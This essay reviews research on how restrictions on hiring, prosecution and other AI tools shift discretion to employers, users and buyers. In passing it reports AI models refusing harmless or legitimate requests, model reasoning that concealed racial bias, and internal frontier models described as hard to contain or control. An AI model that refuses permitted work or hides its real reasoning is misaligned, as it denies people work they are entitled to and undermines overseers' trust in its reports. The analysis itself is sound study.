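The districts had volunteered, but their personnel offices made that decision, not the managers who did the hiring. In a later survey, 60% of those managers viewed the procedure negatively, so the people whose choices it limited were not especially keen on it, perhaps unlike in France. The third district's personnel office was sceptical because it thought anonymity would make it harder to hire a more diverse staff. Even so, managers there interviewed non-Western applicants much less often than Swedish applicants with similar qualifications.

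The last row of the table looks like displacement, but the trial included too few job offers to confirm it. Managers learned the applicants' names after choosing whom to interview, so they could then have rejected people they would previously have left off the list. About a quarter of interviews led to an offer, so eight extra interviews per hundred non-Western applicants should have produced about two extra offers. The estimated effect on offers was close to zero, but with only 167 offers in the data, the margin of error was about four percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish two extra offers per hundred applicants from none.

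The result for women, by contrast, seems too good. Among the people interviewed, women's chances of an offer relative to men's were 24 points better in the anonymous districts, even though interviewers there could see applicants' gender. Perhaps anonymous selection, which gave more weight to formal qualifications, had picked stronger women, or managers in those districts may have been fairer to women all along. On these figures, bias against women fell overall and none of it moved to the interview stage, but the anonymous procedure may not explain all of the improvement.

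### Setting the make-up of a list

Recruiters often search a database of candidates and look only at the first page or two of results. A fair-ranking method limits which candidates the software may put there. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes one such method, which LinkedIn uses in its search tool for recruiters. The method sets a target share for each group, such as the share of women among all qualified candidates, and keeps the list close to that target at every position.

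If the target is 40% women, the first k places must include at least 0.4 × k women, rounded down. If the list has fallen short of that minimum, the method takes the woman with the next highest score. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate, subject to a similar upper limit for each group.

| Place | Women required so far | Best man left | Best woman left | Method picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
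| 1 | 0 | 95 | 84 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 93 | 84 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 84 | Woman |
| 4 | 1 | 90 | 82 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 88 | 82 | Woman |

Ranking by score alone would have put five men in these places. When LinkedIn tested the method, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant effect on its business metrics. But recruiters who see a representative list may still contact an unrepresentative set of people.

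In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Andi Peng and colleagues asked people to choose among candidates for various professions and controlled how many men and women appeared on each list. For some professions, a balanced list was enough to remove the gender gap in whom people recommended, so the gap had come from who was on the list. For others, people kept preferring one gender regardless of the list's gender balance. The gender of the person choosing also affected their choices.

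In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju had participants play employers hiring freelancers for shopping, event staffing or help with moving house, using profiles from the website TaskRabbit. Fair ranking generally led participants to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group, but how much it helped depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

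So bias fell overall in some jobs, while in others part of it remained among the people choosing candidates. I would not call this displacement, because they had those preferences before anyone balanced the list. Recruiters might also react to the method, for example by discounting women they suspect the software has moved up. An employer could test this by giving recruiters the same list with and without an explanation of how the software ordered it.

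### Job adverts after targeting ended

Some people never apply because they never see the advert. In March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers of jobs, housing and credit target people by age, gender or postcode. But advertisers only choose who is eligible to see an advert, and the platform then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had already shown how much this second step mattered. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), they ran job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting and measured who saw them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Adverts for taxi company jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black.

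In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann checked for skew again after the targeting options were removed. They compared adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's delivery drivers are mostly men, while a larger share of Instacart's are women. Facebook's audience for the Instacart advert had a larger share of women than its audience for the Domino's advert. The researchers found no such gender skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can evidently avoid it.

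Ad delivery therefore remained biased after advertisers lost their targeting options. That bias may have accounted for a larger share of any remaining disparity, but these audits don't show that delivery became more skewed in response.

Advertisers also kept a possible workaround, which was to upload a list of people, such as their current employees, and ask Facebook to find similar users. For job adverts, Facebook offered a version of this tool that did not use age or gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues found in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) that this version could produce audiences almost as skewed as the original, because other information about users correlates with age and gender. An employer with a mostly male workforce could have excluded many women this way without intending to. The audit shows that the workaround was possible, but not how many employers used it.

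Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta withdrew that tool and began adjusting delivery directly, starting with housing adverts. Imana and colleagues (2025) found that the adjustment reduced the differences between groups in who saw the adverts. It also made each person more expensive to reach, so the same budget reached fewer people.

### Language models that read résumés

Employers now also use language models to screen applicants, and researchers test these models much as Agan and Starr tested employers. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), an early study by Wilson and Caliskan found that language models disadvantaged applicants with Black or female names even when the résumés were otherwise identical.

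Newer models do better on such tests. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) followed 12 model versions across 40 occupations and found progress, although less explicit biases persisted. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. An earlier field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants.

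In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias in a simple test. Employers' real instructions are usually longer, so they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% then appeared, in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men. This happened in all the models they tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

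Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because models can infer an applicant's race from clues such as their college. *FAIRE* (2025) cites an earlier study in which an OpenAI model without obvious bias still preferred certain racial groups when the text only hinted at race. Karvonen and Marks add that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a constraint inside the model. A model represents a résumé as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track race or gender. The researchers located these patterns using a simple artificial dataset, then set them to the same neutral value for every applicant. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, even with the realistic details included, and the models remained about as capable as before.

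So the bias that returned in realistic settings had stayed in the model, and the simple test had missed it. But the employer's wording affected how much of it appeared. Two companies could buy the same model, give it the same instruction not to discriminate, and get different racial gaps because one of them also asked for only the top 10%. Writing the prompt therefore matters more than it seems to, and an audit such as the one New York City requires will reveal the gap only if it covers the tool as the employer uses it. Vendors' claims are a poor substitute for such an audit. According to *Invisible Filters*, a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms found that vendors often gave no evidence that their efforts to reduce bias had worked.

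### Do recruiters correct the model or copy it?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with the help of a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified, and their names and community group memberships indicated their race. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, people also favoured them in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

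These participants mostly copied a biased model, so its bias carried through to their decisions. Participants with the fair AI did not favour one race over another, as we would expect them to if debiasing a model caused people to reintroduce the bias themselves. This is evidence against displacement, though people who know that researchers are watching may be more careful about race than a busy recruiter.

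Recruiters on a real hiring platform look more independent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists that recruiters built by searching a CV database, lists that an AI matched to the job, and lists produced by a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. If recruiters tend to search by hand for particular kinds of jobs, some of the difference could come from the jobs.

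The two studies' results may differ because participants in the experiment saw the AI's recommendation, while recruiters who searched by hand had to form their own view of the candidates. An employer could test whether this matters by having some recruiters draw up a shortlist before seeing the model's and others after.

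## Who makes the choices a restricted language model leaves open?

Some hiring tools use language models that developers also sell for many other purposes. The same model might screen a résumé and advise a factory manager, so its developer has to set limits without knowing who will ask or why.

Suppose a benefits office gives its caseworkers a language model to help them read applications. Its answers depend on choices at three levels. The developer trains the model and often publishes rules for its behaviour. The office decides which tasks the model is for and writes standing instructions, such as "summarise the file but don't recommend an investigation". The caseworker picks a file and types a question. A caseworker who asks for a summary of one applicant's file and a list of everything suspicious in another's will get very different answers, even if the model treats all applicants alike.

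In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues look for fairness beyond the model itself, as Narayanan does. This is harder with a general-purpose model because the company that supplies it doesn't know the context, and the organisation that builds it into a product may not foresee every use either. Raman and colleagues therefore propose that both organisations collect and share information instead of having to meet a fixed target for outputs, such as the four-fifths rule.

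### Advice that a company can't easily change

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the same three levels and argues that an organisation can adjust its own instructions and questions but can't loosen the limits set in training. Suppose a model recommends the cautious option with probability p when the question is neutral. Park assumes that its answers can move only a limited distance from this starting point, whatever the organisation writes. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To bring the cautious option down to an even chance, the limit must be at least

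−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. The more consistently a model gives one answer, the more room its training must have left for a reversal.

Customers can't observe the limit in a commercial model, so Park tested how easily models changed their advice. Park gave each model 20 business dilemmas, 50 times each. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or keep producing and monitor the contamination. Park then repeated the dilemmas, adding pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis to choose the less cautious option.

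Two of the four models were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment, the training that steers a model toward its developer's values. The other two were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last three rows cover only the dilemmas in which a model leaned toward the cautious option to begin with:

| | Llama before alignment | Llama after alignment | OpenAI's GPT | Anthropic's Claude |
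|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where the model leaned cautious | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cautious answers without pressure | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Cautious answers under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Recommendation reversed under pressure | 67% | 9% | 25% | 2% |

Alignment made Llama more cautious and harder to reverse, but the reversal rates partly reflect where each model started. GPT was more flexible than Llama before alignment, measured by how far their answers moved under pressure (26 points versus 15). It reversed less often because it began at 100%.

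Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem goes further than the experiment supports. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so each kind of pressure was brief. A real company could write several pages of instructions and explain its reasons. The models were also small and dated from 2024 and 2025. And some of the rigidity is probably what a sensible manager would want, since looming bankruptcy is a poor reason to sell food that may soon be unsafe.

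In a second test, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority for each of eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment, shareholders came first in 69% of the rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. Alignment had changed which groups the advice favoured, but the rankings were still about as far from equal treatment as before. A manager who asks for a ranking gets these priorities whether or not anyone at the company has chosen them.

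In this sense the developer gains influence over the company's decisions, but the manager can still ignore the advice. A manager who expects the model to recommend halting production could also ask it without mentioning the rising trend. That would be substitution, but no managers took part in Park's experiment, so it can't show whether this happens. Park does suggest that companies may prefer to hand their most disputed decisions to a model, because a fixed answer can end an internal argument. A recommendation may have given Kentucky's judges similar political cover, but neither effect has been tested.

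### Two answers and twenty-one principles

Many people make decisions at the developer's level. To train a model, developers often pay annotators to pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the annotators' choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much latitude annotators have when they choose between a chatbot's answers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer urges them to see a doctor and mentions a possible brain tumour, while another tells them to relax and sleep more. An annotator who cares most about referring people to experts will prefer the first, and one who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer the second.

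To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which of two answers followed each principle better. It could also judge that neither did. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three categories:

- Consensus, if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- Conflict, if some principles favour one answer and some the other.
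- Indifference, if no principle favours either.

Annotators need discretion in the last two cases. In the first case, the principles determine the answer, so Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice of the other answer arbitrary. When principles conflict, they count how often the annotator sides with each one. If helpfulness and referral to experts conflict in 40 pairs and the annotator sides with referral in 30, referral wins 75% of the time. They convert these results into a rating for each principle, similar to a chess rating, and compare how different annotators and models rank the principles.

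They applied this to two public datasets of human choices, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the pairs. The table gives some of the other results:

| | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Humans picked against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Pairs of principles ranked in the opposite order to humans: | | |
| Two reward models trained on the data | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
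| Llama, before training with its reward model | 69% | 51% |
| Llama, after that training | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the first row. The datasets came without a full list of principles, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators rely on their own intuitions. The annotators may have had good reasons that the 21 principles don't cover. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which answer a principle favours, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When they assessed GPT-4o's own choices in the same way, less than 1% went against the consensus, because GPT-4o had also judged which answer each principle favoured.

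The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well but, more surprisingly, training Llama with these models brought its priorities no closer to the annotators'. So annotators can have a lot of discretion without much effect on the finished model. Commercial developers may transfer these priorities more successfully than the researchers did. The researchers also measured Llama's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, and it might follow different priorities when it writes its own answers.

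A developer could try to reduce annotators' discretion by writing better principles, but Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles creates more chances for conflict, even though it leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers. Making the principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more pairs uncovered. Their argument that rules can change the kind of discretion annotators need without removing it is plausible, though they didn't test it by rewriting the principles.

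### OpenAI retires some of its rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company intended an earlier version to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. That version also gave detailed guidance on tone and formatting.

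On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The division of control stayed much the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers give directions within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

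Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions hadn't changed, the order of authority was essentially the same, and the document still consisted mainly of rules. However, one principle, about controlling and reporting the side effects of a model's actions, moved from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can override. This move may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.

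Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If that's right, the people who choose the training examples and grade the results will have to settle those cases, whatever the published values are. Outsiders would then find it harder to predict a model's behaviour from the Spec. But this is an inference from the document, and nobody has shown that the revision gave trainers more influence.

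OpenAI could train two copies of one model, one on the old version of the Spec and one on the new, and give both the same ambiguous requests. If the second copy's answers varied more, or depended more on who had graded its training, the new Spec would have left more to judgment. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after October 2026 wouldn't settle the question, because the company also changes its models in other ways.

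### A hundred and forty thousand prosecution memos

American companies now sell AI tools that draft charging documents for prosecutors. To find out what such a tool might recommend, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write more than 140,000 legal memos about real police reports (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026).

They started with 20 reports of arrests for shoplifting or drug offences. They made 30 versions of each, half with a typically Black man's name for the suspect and half with a typically white man's name, and also stated the suspect's race. They then added a legal flaw to a copy of each report. Some flaws were minor inconsistencies, while the most severe, such as an unconstitutional search, undermined the whole case.

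The model received every version 30 times with each of four prompts. A prosecutor was the speaker in two of them, one short and one long. In the other two, also one short and one long, the speaker was a defence lawyer who wanted to know what the prosecutor would do. With each memo, the model gave a score out of 100, and anything above 50 favoured charges.

Race made almost no difference. White suspects scored less than half a point higher than Black suspects, which was not statistically significant. The other differences were much larger. The regression results imply roughly these average scores:

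| | Report without an added flaw | Report with a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer, long prompt | 74 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, long prompt | 80 | 49 |
| Defence lawyer, short prompt | 85 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, short prompt | 88 | 60 |

Pulvino and colleagues had no record of what experienced prosecutors would have done with the same reports, so the scores in the first column don't prove that the model was too harsh. Every report involved an arrest, and the evidence in many of them may have justified a charge. The flawed reports are a better test of harshness. With a short prompt, the model favoured charges on average even when the case had a severe flaw. One memo for a defence lawyer predicted that the prosecution would go ahead even though it noted that the substance hadn't tested positive for cocaine.

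The prosecutor's choice of prompt therefore matters a great deal, and the two prompts differed in more than length. The short prompt asked only for a score out of 10 on whether to file charges or dismiss the case. The long one also offered diversion, which sends a suspect to a programme such as drug treatment. It mentioned limited resources and the public interest, and explained what scores above and below 50 meant. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. An office that buys a drafting tool may never see the equivalent wording, because the vendor wrote it.

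Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will also have hidden leanings. That's likely, but these may differ from the leanings of older models. A newer model is probably better at spotting an illegal search, and Pulvino and colleagues suggest that it might also be more sensitive to a suspect's name.

### A fair model with an uneven caseload

Even if a model treats every suspect alike, a general leaning toward prosecution can increase racial disparity when prosecutors use it on some cases and not others. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people from each of two groups. Without the model, prosecutors charge 60% of them. When prosecutors use the model, they follow its advice and charge 90%. The office uses it mainly for shoplifting and minor drug cases, which make up more of the arrests in group B:

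| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases given to the model | 300 | 600 |
| Charged, with the model | 270 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Charged, without the model | 420 (60% of 700) | 240 (60% of 400) |
| Charged in total | 690 (69%) | 780 (78%) |

The office had no gap before it bought the model and now has one of nine points, yet an auditor who swapped the names on the reports would find the model fair. This can happen without any prosecutor being prejudiced. Pulvino and colleagues expect the tools to be most tempting in high-volume, low-level cases.

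Giving the model every case would remove this source of disparity but might leave another. If police search members of B illegally more often, and the model overlooks the same share of illegal searches in both groups, more members of B will face charges that a careful prosecutor would have dropped. Prosecutors who can choose between prompts could also use the short one for some suspects and the long one for others. Rehavi and Starr's findings on charging are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

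None of this shows that debiasing a model moves discretion to prosecutors. The memo experiment involved no prosecutors and didn't compare a debiased model with an earlier version. To test for displacement, an office would need to record which cases its staff gave the model and how they phrased their questions, both before and after the developer changed it. The office would also need to record the cases staff handled without the model, because otherwise it couldn't detect a shift in whose cases they review by hand.

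### After a refusal

A model can also decline to answer, and the user can then give up, reword the question, ask a colleague or try another tool. Developers don't necessarily regard refusing as neutral. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier Model Spec held that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal access to answers. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless questions about tenants' rights from each of two groups. In group A, 80% of the people it refuses reword their question, and half of those get an answer. In group B, only 30% reword theirs, and again half get an answer. Overall, 88% of group A get an answer but only 83% of group B do. The developer's limit affected both groups equally, and the gap came from how often people tried again. People who write confidently, or who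 know that a refusal is often a mistake, might well try again more often.

There is still little evidence on whether this happens in practice. We would need to know whose questions models refuse, who tries again and who leaves. A developer's own records are a poor source for this. A reworded question might come from a nurse explaining why they need to know about overdoses, or from someone inventing a reason. A person who switches to a competitor no longer appears in the records.

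Park's study includes one example of switching. Park had planned to test Google's Gemini as well, but it refused to answer a substantial share of the dilemmas, so the main analysis included only two commercial models, GPT and Claude. If other researchers also leave out models for this reason, the models that refuse most will be underrepresented in studies of how restricted models behave.

Neutral answers raise a related problem. If the benefits office's model lists points for and against an investigation without recommending either, the decision stays with the caseworker, which may be what the office wants. But a caseworker with a mistaken belief about one group could find support for it in a balanced list, much as the group-blind averages in the maths experiment left people's errors uncorrected. Whether caseworkers do this would be easy to test by giving them the same files with a recommendation,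 a balanced list or no answer.

The office could also learn more about refusals than the developer can, because it can see which other tools its staff open and what they do with each file after a refusal. If refusals fell after an update, this information would help the office tell whether the model was answering questions it used to refuse or caseworkers had stopped asking them.

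## Who decides where a restricted system is used, and what replaces it?

A caseworker who gets a refusal can try another tool, and so can an organisation. When a law or a seller limits one system, the organisation can buy from another supplier, ask another body to run the tool, or declare that its own tool falls outside the rule. A developer that doesn't release a model can still let its own staff use it. An audit of the restricted system would miss these deployment choices.

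### Asking the police next door

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin did the same in 2020. An officer in either city could still send a suspect's photo to a neighbouring force and ask it to run the search. The Washington Post found records of such requests in 2024. According to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, San Francisco's police had asked five times and received no matches. Austin's had asked at least 13 times, with more success.

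Whether this is discretion or evasion depends on each ban's wording. A San Francisco police spokesman told the Post that the requests had broken the city's rules. In Massachusetts, Easthampton's ban lets police use a result from another police force as evidence, but not one from a business, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021). Northampton's police chief thought the department could accept results from both. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, because that city's law has no such exceptions.

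The five known requests were spread over about five years, while Detroit's police, who had no ban, reported 70 searches in roughly half a year. The true number of requests may be higher, since the Post could count only those that left a record. San Francisco's former district attorney Chesa Boudin said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it", according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. To tell whether the bans increased these requests, we would also need to know how often officers asked their neighbours before the bans. But on this evidence, outside searches replaced only a small part of what a large department could have done itself.

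### When large companies stopped selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it.

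Police had plenty of other suppliers. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments, and many departments already bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, which supplied Detroit. Clearview AI had built a database from photos on social media and other websites, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had searched it nearly a million times.

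That figure shows that police kept using facial recognition, but not that they changed supplier because of the halt. Amazon had some police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon, but most departments had no Amazon system to replace. To measure displacement, we would have to check which of Amazon's former customers bought another system.

### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is much better documented, in large part by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. By early 2026, the terms for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

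These prohibitions limited use rather than outputs. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Output constraints had caused trouble only at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

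In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The department objected to a private company having a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

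Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck it down as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she noted that the department was free to choose its supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic had shown in Lin's court that it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had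 delivered, but a model can still refuse a request because of its training.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials supported a rehearing.

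### What replaced Claude

The War Department reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day Trump issued the order. In May it announced agreements with eight companies to supply its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Michael as saying that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas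 de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact. Both men had reason to say the move had gone well, and neither offered any measurements.

OpenAI set out its side of the deal, including some of the contract's wording, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Compared with Anthropic's terms, it has weaker prohibitions but gives the company more technical control:

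| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Listed restrictions on use | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control |
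| Technical control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs its own safety filters in the cloud, with its staff involved |

OpenAI argues that its technical controls make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. This may be right for requests the filters can recognise, but the clause on weapons depends partly on policy that the department writes. OpenAI says its contract fixes today's standards even if the law or the policy later changes, but the only dated policy in the published wording is a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons.

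The department may also have wanted fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected this language. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

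This is the clearest case of an organisation changing supplier because of a limit. The department now has more discretion over military uses that Anthropic's terms ruled out. The work is classified, so we don't know whether the department has used that discretion. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Some of the work would probably have moved anyway, since Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

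### An employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, restricts hiring tools that score or rank candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a work sample, the law applies, but it doesn't if the weights change to 33%, 34% and 33%. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and others may never see the weights.

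In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may have had no automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful.

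Nearly all the audits they found reported selection-rate ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Hiring tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result also has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. As with the French firms that volunteered for anonymous hiring, the employers we can observe may differ from the rest.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose this.

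In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints, which candidates can hardly make if they don't know a tool scored them, and it had received only two in two years.

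This evidence shows that the law gave employers a new and important choice, but it doesn't show that discretion moved when the law took effect, because nobody had counted how employers used these tools beforehand. The city could learn more by requiring a sample of employers to declare every scoring tool they use, including those they consider exempt.

### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

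Even an employer that accepts the audit can choose which model to submit. Developers often train many versions of a model, and two versions can be equally accurate but make their mistakes about different people. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developers can use this freedom to reduce disparities without losing accuracy.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 300 of each are suitable:

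| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected (suitable) | 300 (200) | 280 (190) |
| Women selected (suitable) | 210 (155) | 250 (175) |
| Mistakes, out of 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.70 | 0.89 |

A mistake here means selecting an unsuitable person or missing a suitable one. Both models are right 80% of the time, but only Model Y passes the four-fifths rule. A developer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model Y and might choose Model X without noticing the difference. A fairness test can help by making the developer look for a model like Model Y.

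The same search can also defeat the test. Suppose a developer has ten models that would all select 30% of men and 22.5% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. It tests them on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. By chance, each model has about a one in five chance of scoring 0.80 or more. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one model passes would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Results from models tested on the same people tend to be high or low together, so the real chance is lower, though still higher than for one model. The developer can then submit the model with the best result, whose ratio will probably fall back toward 0.75 when real candidates apply. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this kind of problem *D-hacking*, by analogy with researchers who try many analyses until one gives a significant result.

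Testing the chosen model on new applicants would catch most of this luck, though it would miss a model that passes for women as a whole but treats older women badly. Amsterdam's correction for nationality similarly widened the gap for full-time parents. An auditor should therefore ask how many models the developer tried, which groups it compared, and why it chose this one.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

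A developer can also respond to limits on a model by not selling it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

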